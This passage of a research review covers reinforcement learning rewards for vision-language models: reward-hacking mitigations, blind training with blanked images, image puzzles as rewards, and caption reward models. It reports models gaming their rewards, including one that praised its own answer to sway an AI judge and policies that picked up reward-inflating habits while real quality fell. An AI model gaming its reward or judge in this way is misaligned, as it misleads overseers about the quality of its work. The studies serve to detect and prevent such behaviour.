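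Two more proposals change the update but not the reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) takes a few steps of supervised training on clean data, then restricts reinforcement learning to the directions in which those steps moved the weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives less weight to responses whose advantage could easily change sign if the reward model were slightly different. This method worked better than two alternatives in a small simulation. Both proposals target text models.

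### Penalties that change during training

Developers can also penalize particular tricks. In early runs for *Vero* (2026), a project on visual reasoning, the model praised its own answers to get a better score from an AI judge. In one response, it wrote that the answer met every requirement. Strict instructions to the judge, including a penalty for such remarks, stopped this.

This approach requires someone to notice each trick. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automates the search with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 responses with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can propose one new penalty. A smaller judge then checks every response for all the active penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 points from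 the reward. The method drops a penalty when the policy stops triggering it.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on two text tasks, counselling and creative writing. When they used only the reward model, the reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and nearly every story eventually included the word "galactic". The table shows the benchmark scores, on a different scale for each task.

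| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Writing, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The same language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. But Dynalize's late score was also higher when Kimi-K3 did the grading, at 4.05 compared with 3.59.

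Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They retrained it on the original set of about 30,000 preference pairs plus about 15,000 new ones that marked the discovered habits as worse. Its accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a policy trained on it still hacked the reward, mostly with new habits.

Dynalize can address a habit only after it has appeared in several responses, and running the judge on every response takes extra computation. A multimodal version would also need to give the images to both the model that proposes penalties and the judge.

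## Does rewarding correct answers teach a model to look at the image?

A verifier that makes no mistakes can still reward a model for answering without the image, as in the toy shop example. A stricter answer checker can't help in that case, because the answer is correct. Reward models can learn similar text-only shortcuts from preference data.

Researchers use blind training to test how much a model's improvement depends on learning from images. They train one copy of the model normally and another on the same questions with every image removed or blanked, keeping the reward, the answer key and the number of training steps the same. Then they test both copies with real images. The blind copy had no images to learn from, so any improvement must come from something else, such as the wording of the questions or practice at reasoning. If it improves almost as much as the normal copy, a higher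 score after normal training is weak evidence that the reward taught the model to use images.

Blind training tests the reward by showing what it can teach a model without images, whereas blanking the images only at test time shows whether a finished model uses them.

### Geometry with gray canvases

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on 1,288 geometry problems for 100 steps of GRPO. They froze the vision encoder, which turns an image into features for the language model. The questions came with the real diagram, a written caption of it, no image, or a plain gray canvas. The untrained model answered 17.5% of 601 test questions correctly with real images and 6.8% without them. The table shows the gains in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

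| Training input | Gain, tested with real images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain, tested without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 23.8 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Captions | 17.1 | 72% | 3.7 |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% | 4.4 |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 | 52% | 3.2 |

The share was even higher for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training with real images added 149 correct answers, and training with gray canvases added 116, or 78% as many. The 95% confidence interval is 64% to 92%. It reflects only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, because each kind of training was run once.

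These shares measure how much of the normal model's gain was available without images. They don't divide that gain into visual and non-visual parts, because two copies of the model can reach similar scores by learning different things.

The last column shows that the models trained on gray canvases lost most of their improvement when the test images were removed, even though they had learned nothing from images in training. They probably got better at choosing a theorem and working through the algebra, which only helps if they can also read the lengths and angles in the diagram. They could already do some of this reading before training.

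Better formatting explains only part of the gain. On the 497 questions where the checker could already extract an answer from the untrained model's response, training with gray canvases still produced 51% of the gain from training with real images.

### What an unanswerable question can teach

A physics problem may be impossible to solve without its diagram, but thousands of such problems share typical formulas, answer ranges and sets of options. A model can therefore sometimes guess correctly without using the diagram, and GRPO reinforces whatever led to that answer.

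In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested where these gains come from. They used GPT-5-mini to select about 8,000 physics problems and 22,000 mathematics problems that need their images, then trained models on them with every image replaced by a black one. When they also deleted a quarter of the text, Qwen3-VL-4B still gained up to 26.6 points on MathVerse and 19.0 on MMK12, two mathematics tests with normal images. When they deleted all the text, the gain fell to almost zero on MathVerse and less than one point on MMK12. So the model had been learning mostly from the text.

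Removing only the answer options often reduced the gains in mathematics, but no single kind of text accounted for the gains in physics. The researchers also blacked out between 10% and 90% of the training images. The gains stayed positive and followed no clear trend, so they are unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of training only on black images.

They also checked how much of the improvement came from learning the format. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B had reached 90% of the format reward, it gained another 21.2 points on MMK12 with normal training and 19.1 with blind training. On MathVerse it gained another 9.6 points with normal training and 3.9 with blind training, so the real images seem to have mattered more there.

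The SeePhys Pro benchmark has 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions. The first is all text. The second moves the structure of the system, such as a circuit layout, into a diagram. The third also moves the labels and quantities into the diagram, and the fourth puts the whole problem into one picture. Across 15 models, average accuracy fell from 49.2% on the text version to 35.8% on the all-image version, and the largest drop came when the labels and quantities were moved. A group of high-school students scored about the same on the text and all-image versions, at 54% and 56%.

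Training on physics problems raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on every version but didn't close the gap.

| Training | Text only | All in the image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Real images | 18.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Black images | 20.9 | 13.0 | 7.9 |

Xiang and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that neither kind of training improved visual grounding, but most of the widening follows from the higher scores. If both scores had grown in the same proportion, the gap would have reached about 6.5 points after training with real images and 7.4 after training with black ones. More strikingly, training with black images worked at least as well as training with real ones, even on the version where the image holds the whole problem. On PhyX and OlympiadBench, two other physics tests, the same model clearly gained more from real images.

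### Using an image is not the same as learning from one

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with images on ViRL39K, a public collection of problems, and removed images only at test time. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

| Training algorithm | Tested with real images | Tested with a blank image | Tested with text only |
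|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

The model trained with GRPO kept 94% of its accuracy without images, and the one trained with DAPO did slightly better without them. Gao and colleagues conclude that the models had become "blind reasoners" that exploit patterns in language.

That may be too strong, because a model can also score well without images if the questions don't need them. A fairer measure subtracts the accuracy c expected from random guessing:

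blind retention = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

Ye and colleagues applied it to the untrained 3-billion-parameter model. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without. Its raw retention was 83%, but the corrected figure was only 27%, because guessing alone would score 37.7%. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, the raw figure was 85% and the corrected one was 66%. Even a model with no reinforcement learning can apparently solve much of MathVerse, one of the six benchmarks in the table above, from the text alone.

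The two studies also got different results on the same set of geometry problems. The GRPO model in *Thinking with Deltas* scored 40.2% on Geometry3K with real images and 37.8% with blank ones. The 7-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained on real images scored 48.3% with real images and 12.5% with blank ones. Neither study explains the difference. The model in *Thinking with Deltas* may have memorized some test problems, perhaps because ViRL39K contains them. When Ye and colleagues trained on ViRL39K, they used a version with such overlaps removed.

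A published example suggests the same thing. When asked about a bar chart, a model listed the same eight bar heights with a blank image as with the real chart. It can't have guessed them all, so if the match is real, the model had memorized the chart. However, another model shortened these transcripts for publication, so the match could be an editing error. Memorization would be a problem with the data, and it would make the reward look worse than it is.

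### Reading a marked value and finding a named point

Benchmark scores reflect a mix of skills, so Ye and colleagues built tests for particular skills. Each test asks the same question about pairs of images that differ in one fact, which changes the answer. The model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so a model that ignores the images scores zero because it gives the same answer twice.

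In one test, a marker shows the model which point in a plot to read. In another, the question only names the point, so the model must find it before reading its coordinate. The geometry training improved the small model's accuracy at reading marked values by 14.3 points with real images and by 13.8 with gray canvases. Its accuracy at finding named points changed by +1.8 with real images, too little to distinguish from zero, and by −2.8 with gray canvases. Real images therefore added almost nothing to either skill at this size.

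Longer training made the model worse at finding points. Two runs of 400 steps used real images throughout and also trained the vision encoder. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Step | Geometry, run 1 | Geometry, run 2 | Named points, run 1 | Named points, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 44.7 |
| 300 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
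| 400 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

A developer who looked only at the geometry scores would see an improvement of more than 25 points and miss the loss. The cause is uncertain because these runs differed from the 100-step experiments in length, data filter, reward and whether the encoder was trained.

Separate training runs produced mostly the same errors. In the shorter experiment, three runs on gray canvases each failed on about 50 of the pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. They also nearly always gave the same wrong answer, most often 1 where the correct answer was −1. Models trained on real images often made the same mistakes, so the gray canvases can't be the cause. It seems more likely that the reward strengthened habits the model already had.

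### Tasks that need the image

Ye and colleagues propose that answering a training question correctly should require the visual evidence, and that the question should be neither too easy nor too hard to learn from. They call this visual resolvability.

One scene from Ye and colleagues shows eight labelled points on a coordinate grid. The question is, "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In an altered version of the scene, K8 has moved to (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6. The question is the same, so only the image distinguishes the two scenes. The question also doesn't name K8, so the model has to work out which point to read. Ye and colleagues call this skill discovery.

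Other pairs change which point is lowest, or change the image without affecting the answer. This teaches the model to respond only to changes that affect the answer.

To check that the image was necessary, they sampled 16 responses to every question without it. Only 133 of 46,080 were correct, or 0.3%. The second half of the rule matters because GRPO learns about correctness only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the model is right with probability p, a group of G responses is mixed with probability

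1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With five responses per question, as in this study, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is 94% for a question the model gets right half the time, but only 10% for one it gets right 2% of the time.

The training set had 2,880 questions about scenes with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate, as above, and the rest asked only for the label of the right point. The reward weighted correctness and format equally, and the vision encoder stayed frozen. On new scenes with 20 points, the 7-billion-parameter model's discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100.

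In one of two controls that used gray canvases, the trained model took the test with gray canvases in place of the scenes, and its accuracy was zero. It always answered 0, which is not one of the 14 possible coordinates. Random guessing would have scored about 7%. The model therefore uses the image, but the geometry models trained on gray images did too, so this control alone can't show what the model learned from.

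For that, Ye and colleagues trained other copies of the model on gray canvases and tested them on the real scenes. These runs stopped at step 30, so the fair comparison is with the normal model at step 30. The table also includes a run in which the prompt contained both the image and a caption.

| Training for 30 steps | Discovery accuracy with real images | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | – |
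| Real images | 74.6 | 4 |
| Gray canvases | 39.3 | 4 |
| Real images with captions | 54.5 | 3 |

With gray canvases, the model learned nothing useful. It earned almost no reward for correct answers, at most about 5% by the end, so it had little to learn from except the format. This rules out format practice as the source of the improvement.

The run with captions is more informative because its correctness reward was as high as in normal training, at 97–99%. About half of the training questions could be answered from the captions alone, and the model gained only 12 points, compared with about 32 for normal training. Having the image in the prompt was not enough to teach the model to look at it when the captions made the reward easier to earn. Even with captions at test time, the models trained with captions did worse than the normally trained ones did with images alone.

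The reward was also a poor guide to progress in the normal run. It passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, while accuracy on denser scenes kept rising until about step 75.

The new skill carried over to the separate test of finding named points, where accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. But accuracy at reading marked plots and tables in other visual formats rose by at most 5.3 points, so the benefit may be limited to plots that resemble the training scenes.

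After 30 steps of training only on such scenes, the model's score on ordinary problems from ViRL39K had fallen from 50.9% to 41.9%. A mixture with one-third constructed scenes kept the score at 51.9% and still produced a discovery gain of 27.5 points, compared with 33.0 for the scenes alone. Training on ordinary problems alone raised the ViRL39K score to 54.8% but left discovery unchanged. Each mixture had only one run.

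### Adding the image to the objective

Most existing training questions don't meet this design rule, and rewriting them all would be a large job. Gao and colleagues keep the questions and the reward and change the objective that training maximizes. The model processes each of its responses with three versions of the image: the original, one with random patches masked, and one with added noise. The new objective is

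J = J_GRPO + 0.01 · KL(original ‖ masked) − 0.01 · KL(original ‖ noisy) − 0.05 · (H_masked + H_noisy)

Each KL term measures how much the model's token probabilities change when the image changes. The objective encourages a large change when patches are missing and a small one when the image is only noisy. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the predictions, and the last term penalizes it to keep the model from becoming uniformly unsure whenever an image is altered.

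Suppose the model is about to write a bar's height and gives "60" a probability of 90%. If masking the bar lowers this to 30%, the divergence is about 0.79, counting only whether the token is "60" or not. If the model had guessed 60 from the question alone, masking might lower the probability only to 88%, for a divergence of 0.002. The added term therefore favours predictions that depend on the bar.

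With GRPO, the new objective raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 62.0% to 65.2% on the six general benchmarks and from 70.4% to 76.4% on the four medical ones. The average over all ten rose from 65.4% to 69.7%, compared with 68.1% for masking alone and 67.0% for noise alone. Medical images needed lighter masking, at 20% of patches instead of 60%, probably because heavy masking hides small lesions.

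These gains don't prove that the model relies more on the image. The blank-image tests covered only the models trained with ordinary GRPO and DAPO, so they provide no before-and-after comparison for the new objective. A model could also learn to react to missing patches without reading the visible ones any better. Another approach is to directly reward the perception steps in a response.

### When ordinary rewards do improve the use of images

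The results for larger models and for games are more encouraging. In the geometry experiment by Ye and colleagues, training with real images raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score for finding named points by 3.5 points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8), and by 3.8 on a freshly generated copy of the test. Training with gray canvases raised the scores by only 1.2 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. The effect is small, but it suggests that a larger model can learn some grounding from ordinary problems, even when it could get most of its benchmark gain without images.

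In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in four environments, including a grid with holes to avoid, a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated home. The reward depended mainly on completing the task. Success on the grid rose from 16% to 78%. The researchers then asked the model simple questions about still images from each environment, such as how many holes a map contains. Accuracy rose by as much as 11 points, although the training did not include these questions. Supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations did not produce this improvement.

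To locate the change, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct answer from the model's internal features. On the grid, probes on the vision encoder stayed between 66% and 69% accurate throughout training, while probes on a middle layer of the language model improved from 81% to 92%. It seems that the encoder kept supplying much the same information and the language model got better at using it. This fits the result on the coordinate scenes, where the 7-billion-parameter model improved even though its encoder was frozen.

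The language model's attention to image tokens also rose slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358 relative to the average token. To test whether this could matter, Zhang and colleagues increased attention to image tokens in the untrained model. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on the grid and by 1 to 3 points in the other environments. Judging by the percentages, the test set seems to have about 180 grid images, so the 5-point gain would be only nine questions. This is modest evidence that attention is one of several causes.

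The comparison was with supervised fine-tuning rather than blind training, so it doesn't directly show how much the model learned from the images. But an agent that can't see the holes will have trouble avoiding them. Such environments nearly meet the design rule by accident, which may be why an ordinary reward worked.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new questions about each of 540 images. They varied how much of the original question Gemini could use, and for the hardest version they gave it only the image. Six open models answered 1–9% of the questions correctly without the image. When given the image, Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3% on the original questions and 42.0% on the hardest ones.

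They then trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on 440 of the images. Accuracy improved on all four versions, and the gains carried over to a separate set of images from other sources. Singla and colleagues conclude that training can reduce a model's reliance on text. This is plausible, since guessing gains little on these questions. But as the gray-canvas geometry models show, improving on questions that need the image doesn't prove that a model learned from images. Comparing the model with a copy trained without the images would help to settle this.

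### Is a blind gain reward hacking?

Whether gray-canvas training counts as reward hacking depends on the true objective. If the trainers wanted correct answers to geometry questions, the training served that objective, because accuracy on new questions with real images rose from 17.5% to about 30%. By the usual definitions this is ordinary learning, much as a student gets better at geometry by practising algebra without diagrams.

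The results are less favourable if the trainers want answers based on the image. The same small models got slightly worse at finding named points. In the 400-step runs with real images, models rewarded for correct answers scored about 4 to 5 points lower on this test than the untrained model. If finding points is the trainers' true objective, this drop meets even the narrow definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires the true objective to end below its starting value.

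The run with captions falls in between. Its reward was nearly perfect, but its discovery accuracy improved much less than it did with the same reward and no captions. Whether this counts as hacking matters less than the fact that the reward couldn't reveal the difference.

Whether a model looks at the image matters in practice for some uses, such as reading medical scans. A model that answers from what scans usually show, rather than from the scan itself, will be right about most patients but wrong about the unusual cases that scans are often meant to find.

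These five studies trained only Qwen models. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which some Qwen models improved at mathematics even with random or incorrect rewards, so these models may have skills that almost any training brings out. Blind gains could be smaller in other model families.

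## Can verifiable rewards be made without human labels?

A program can rotate a photo by a set angle, have a model predict that angle, and check the answer without human labels. It can do the same after cutting a photo into tiles or hiding part of it. Researchers call this kind of training self-supervised because the answers come from the data itself. These puzzles can be made from any photo, whereas the coordinate scenes described earlier had automatic answer keys only because a program had drawn them.

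### From a photo to a reward

Suppose a program cuts a photo of a dog on a lawn into quarters and shows them as tiles 1 to 4 in this order: bottom right, top left, bottom left, top right. The model has to list the tile numbers that restore the photo, row by row. The correct answer is "2, 4, 3, 1" because the top-left quarter is tile 2, the top-right quarter is tile 4, and the bottom row is tiles 3 and 1. The program recorded this answer when it shuffled the tiles.

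A puzzle with four tiles has 24 possible orders, so a random guess is right 4.2% of the time. *SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 3.2% before training, no better than chance. In *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), models guessed at random even on two-tile puzzles before training, but solved them almost perfectly afterwards.

In a GRPO group of 16 guesses at a four-tile puzzle, there is about an even chance that at least one is right, so learning can begin. Nine tiles have 362,880 orders, and 16 guesses would include the right one in only about one group in 23,000. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, therefore give partial credit. If m of K tiles are in the right place, the reward is

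r = 1 if m = K, otherwise r = 0.2 × m / K

An answer that repeats a number gets 0, because otherwise a model could answer "5" for all nine places and always get one right. Without partial credit, the model failed to learn nine-tile puzzles at all. The factor of 0.2 only matters once a group contains a complete solution, because until then it shrinks all the accuracy rewards equally and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it out.

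### Four puzzles and a large gain

*SSL4RL* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on four puzzles, one at a time. The model had to identify which of four angles an image had been rotated by, put four tiles in order, say which quarter of a photo a patch came from, or decide whether two altered views came from the same photo. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. MMBench and SEED-Bench are broad tests of image understanding, RealWorldQA covers everyday scenes, and in the ImageNet test the model must choose the right name from 200 options.

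| Puzzle | MMBench | SEED-Bench | RealWorldQA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 60.8 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| Rotation | 80.4 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 58.5 |
| Four tiles | 77.8 | 67.7 | 62.2 | 60.8 |
| Same photo or not | 69.3 | 61.9 | 58.0 | 61.8 |
| Position of a patch | 80.1 | 69.8 | 59.9 | 67.1 |

The same-photo puzzle was so easy that the model soon earned nearly the maximum reward, which left it little to learn from. Stronger alterations to the views raised the MMBench score from 69.3% to 77.9%. Harder versions of the other puzzles did little good. A finer grid raised the position score to 81.0%, but 45-degree angles lowered the rotation score to 79.2% and using nine tiles lowered the tile score to 75.1%. The tile puzzle gave no partial credit, which may explain why its harder version did worse.

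The 7-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.4 points on MMBench from the original puzzles. A harder task, recognizing an altered copy of a photo among similar-looking photos, raised its average on four other benchmarks from 57.6% to 62.6%. The puzzles also raised the MMBench score of a model from another family, Google's Gemma3-4B, from 78.3% to as much as 81.4%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the largest gains. First, for the MMBench results, Guo and colleagues made the training puzzles from about 4,000 MMBench examples. The model didn't train on the benchmark's questions or answers, but it had already seen the images. Second, much of the gain came from questions about social relations. Accuracy on these rose from 38% to between 81% and 88% whichever puzzle the model trained on, including the one that lowered the overall score. Because this gain hardly depends on the puzzle,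 it may come from a change in how the model answers rather than from better vision.

### Five puzzles on general photos

Xie and colleagues instead trained on 118,000 photos from COCO, a general collection, and tested each model on 13 benchmarks. They used rotation, a nine-tile puzzle with partial credit, and three new puzzles. In the new puzzles, the model picks the crop most similar to a reference, picks the piece that fills a gap, or matches six numbered points in a photo to the same points in a distorted copy.

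Training on all five raised the average score from 54.9% to 58.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.9% to 62.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Several 7-billion-parameter models trained with supervised rewards for reasoning scored between 58.5% and 60.2% on the same tests. On MMBench, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points, much less than in *SSL4RL*. Its score before training was 77.2% here but 73.0% in *SSL4RL*, so part of the larger gain in *SSL4RL* may reflect test conditions that lowered the untrained model's score.

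In *SSL-R1*, training on a single puzzle added 1.5 to 2.1 points to the 13-benchmark average, and training on all five added 3.4. Guo and colleagues had found no benefit from combining puzzles. Longer training may explain some of the larger gain from combining them in *SSL-R1*, because the combined runs lasted 2,000 steps and the single-puzzle runs 1,000. Harder versions of the puzzles usually helped, but finer rotation angles again made the results worse.

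### Does skill at puzzles transfer?

Xie and colleagues also tested each trained model on the other puzzles. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Trained on | Six points | Four tiles | Rotation | Similar crop | Missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.1 | 4.2 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| No puzzles | 0.0 | 3.2 | 18.6 | 47.3 | 17.7 |
| Six points | 92.2 | 6.7 | 26.1 | 93.4 | 23.1 |
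| Nine tiles | 0.1 | 56.7 | 27.7 | 92.6 | 25.8 |
| Rotation | 0.1 | 6.7 | 99.7 | 88.7 | 25.2 |
| Similar crop | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.4 | 98.1 | 13.6 |
| Missing piece | 0.1 | 7.8 | 32.2 | 85.0 | 74.1 |
| All five | 89.9 | 54.0 | 99.7 | 97.7 | 68.2 |

A model that solved nearly every rotation puzzle still did no better than chance at choosing a missing piece. Training on the other puzzles greatly improved performance only on the similar-crop puzzle. With so little transfer between puzzles, it isn't obvious why training on them would improve the model's vision and thereby raise its benchmark scores.

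The best evidence that they do comes from gains on tests that require the same skill as the puzzle. Training on the point-matching puzzle raised accuracy on DA-2K, a test of depth perception, by 6.3 percentage points, while no other single puzzle raised it by more than 2.5. Wu and colleagues found a clearer pattern with the 7-billion-parameter model. In one of their puzzles, the model orders six points in an indoor scene from nearest to farthest, and a depth sensor provides the answer key. Training on this puzzle raised the DA-2K score from 54.5% to 71.6% and the score on another spatial test, SAT-Real, from 48.7% to 64.0%. Scores on six other spatial benchmarks rose by only 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points.

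Another of their puzzles asks for the original order of six shuffled video clips. With 16 frames per video, training on this puzzle raised the score on AoTBench, which tests the direction of time, from 45.5% to 51.7%. Scores on 12 other video benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Better formatting or general practice at answering probably would not produce a gain so concentrated on one benchmark. These effects could still explain many of the smaller gains, and blind training on the same puzzles would help to show how much they contribute.

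Reinforcement learning on image puzzles also transferred better than supervised fine-tuning on the same puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy at locating described objects from 71.9% to 74.5%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 66.6%.

### A game with a blindfolded player

Games can also supply rewards. In *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays all five roles in a guessing game. Four players see an image, while the fifth, the spy, gets a blank one. All five take turns giving clues about the image over two rounds, and the four who saw it then vote on who the spy is. The program has a record of who got the blank image, so it can check every vote. The reward is 1 for a correct vote, −0.5 for "don't know" and −1 for a wrong vote.

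The votes also determine the reward for the clues. The spy receives

r = −0.1 × (v − u)

where v is the number of votes against the spy and u is the average number against each of the other players. If three players identify the spy and one accuses a fellow player, v is 3, u is 0.25 and the spy's reward is −0.275. The other four receive a total of +0.275, with the smallest share going to the player who was wrongly accused.

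Only the reward for voting is verifiable. The reward for clues depends on voters that are copies of the policy, so it shares the weaknesses of an AI judge. When Wang and colleagues trained only clue-giving, progress stopped early because the voters weren't good enough at identifying the spy. They got better results by alternating between training clue-giving and voting.

Neither reward checks whether a clue is true. The spy even earns reward for convincingly describing an image it can't see, a behavior developers usually try to prevent. The model is told when it is the spy, so it may not do this outside the game, but confirming that would require a hallucination test.

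Training on the game with 2,000 computer-drawn scenes raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six mathematics and logic benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.3%. The model that Meng and colleagues trained on mathematics problems scored 42.9%. Two InternVL3 models gained 1.6 and 1.8 points, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. A version trained on photos gained 3.4 points on the mathematics and logic tests but only 0.8 to 2.4 on four image-focused tests, so the game seems to improve reasoning more than vision.

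### Shortcuts, and what puzzles can't teach

An exact answer key doesn't guarantee that a model solves a puzzle in the intended way. The last frame of one video clip is almost identical to the first frame of the next, so a model could order clips by matching frames. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues cut 5% of the frames from each end of every clip. Their image tiles fit together exactly, so a model might still match colours along the edges without recognizing what the photo shows.

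The rotation puzzles in *SSL4RL* and *SSL-R1* show both the original photo and the rotated one. Guo and colleagues suggest that rotation helps because it conflicts with patterns the model has learned, such as people standing upright. But the model can find the angle just by comparing the two pictures, so it may not need to use those patterns.

Some puzzles also have more than one reasonable answer. If two tiles show only blue sky and look identical, a model that swaps them still loses reward because the answer key contains only one order.

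More fundamentally, the answer key contains only what the program did to the image. It can't supply the name of an unfamiliar animal or the meaning of a shadow on a medical scan. The ImageNet gains suggest that puzzles can help a model use names it already knows, but puzzles can't teach it new ones. Puzzles also can't show whether an answer is helpful, a request is safe, or a description mentions what matters. In *SSL4RL*, GPT-4o still preferred the captions of puzzle-trained models more often, though the puzzles never scored captions. But in one of these captions, the model interpreted "1 0 0" on a scoreboard as a player having won all three sets, which the numbers don't support.

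### A reward model trained on edited captions

Scoring descriptions requires a different kind of reward. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* builds a reward model without human preference labels by adding a small scoring head to a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. The frozen model processes the image, the prompt and the response, and its weights never change. The head takes the internal features of the response's tokens at one intermediate layer, averages them into a list of numbers h, and computes the score

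s = w · h

Training adjusts only the weights w, using a version of the Bradley–Terry loss. The 2-billion-parameter model has just 2,048 of them.

In each training pair, the preferred response is a caption for a photo and the rejected one is usually an edited copy. Simple rules swap colours, numbers, sizes and spatial words, so a red fence might become a blue fence with every other word unchanged. Other edits reorder the caption or attach the end of a different one. Creating the pairs requires no AI model, and a single processor core can produce 22,000 of them in 10 seconds.

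Editing one word keeps the author, style and length the same, so the head can't use them to tell the two captions apart. In a separate test, people wrote the preferred captions and a model wrote the rejected ones. The head learned to recognize human writing and scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, worse than guessing.

The method still depends on human work, because people wrote the original captions and the researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose the layer. Using that layer instead of the last one improved the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.8 points, excluding the safety and visual-question categories.

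With a 32-billion-parameter model, the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o. Most of this lead comes from the hallucination pairs, which make up 60% of the benchmark and closely resemble the training edits. The head was right on 81.0% of these pairs but only 47.5% of general ones. With the benchmark's three categories weighted equally, it scored 64.9%. It was about level with GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench 2. On the latter, the same Qwen model scored 64.6% when prompted as a judge, compared with 59.9% for the head, but the head takes less computation.

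### Why benchmark rank was a poor guide

Models that score similarly on one benchmark can differ much more on another. The researchers separated the edited captions by whether CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image, could detect the edits. They trained one head on captions with edits CLIP could detect and another on captions with edits it couldn't. On the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the heads scored 60.3% and 59.7%. On the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, they scored 78.4% and 72.0%.

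The researchers then used the heads for best-of-N selection among 16 responses to each of 500 hard questions about photos. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

| How the answer was selected | 2-billion policy | 8-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no selection | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Most common answer | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Likelihood under an untrained model | 71.4 | 76.0 |
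| 2-billion head | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8-billion head | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect selection | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The 8-billion head did better than the 2-billion one on VL-RewardBench but was worse at choosing among answers from the 8-billion policy. Both heads clearly beat a majority vote at that task, because the policy often repeated the same wrong answer. The untrained model also clearly beat the vote, just by favouring the responses to which it assigned the highest probability, so the gain doesn't show that training the head was useful.

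None of the scoring heads trained on edits reduced hallucinations when used to choose captions. They could tell a caption from a copy with one added error at least 93% of the time, but they couldn't identify the most accurate of 16 different captions. Hu and colleagues found that judges with higher benchmark scores selected better responses, so the failure may be specific to scoring heads like these. It still shows that developers should test a reward model on responses from their own policy.

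### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

The researchers next trained the head on the policy's own mistakes. They sampled responses from the policy and used lightweight verifiers to sort them into good and bad. The verifier compared answers to questions with an answer key, and for captions it used CHAIR, which checks for objects that a caption mentions but the photo doesn't contain. The researchers then paired good and bad responses to the same prompt, which gave 3,462 training pairs.

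When the retrained head chose among 16 captions, the share of its choices that mentioned an object not in the image fell by 5.1 points, from about 37% to 32%. On caption prompts excluded from training, the share fell by 4.1 points. Perfect selection would have lowered it to about 8%, so the head missed most of the possible improvement. Although retraining made the head better at selecting this policy's captions, its score for judging pairs on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%.

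CHAIR both labelled the training pairs and measured the result, so the improvement may not extend to errors CHAIR doesn't detect, such as a wrong colour. A caption can also pass by mentioning fewer objects. The loop needs no new annotation, but its answer keys and object lists come from existing labelled datasets.

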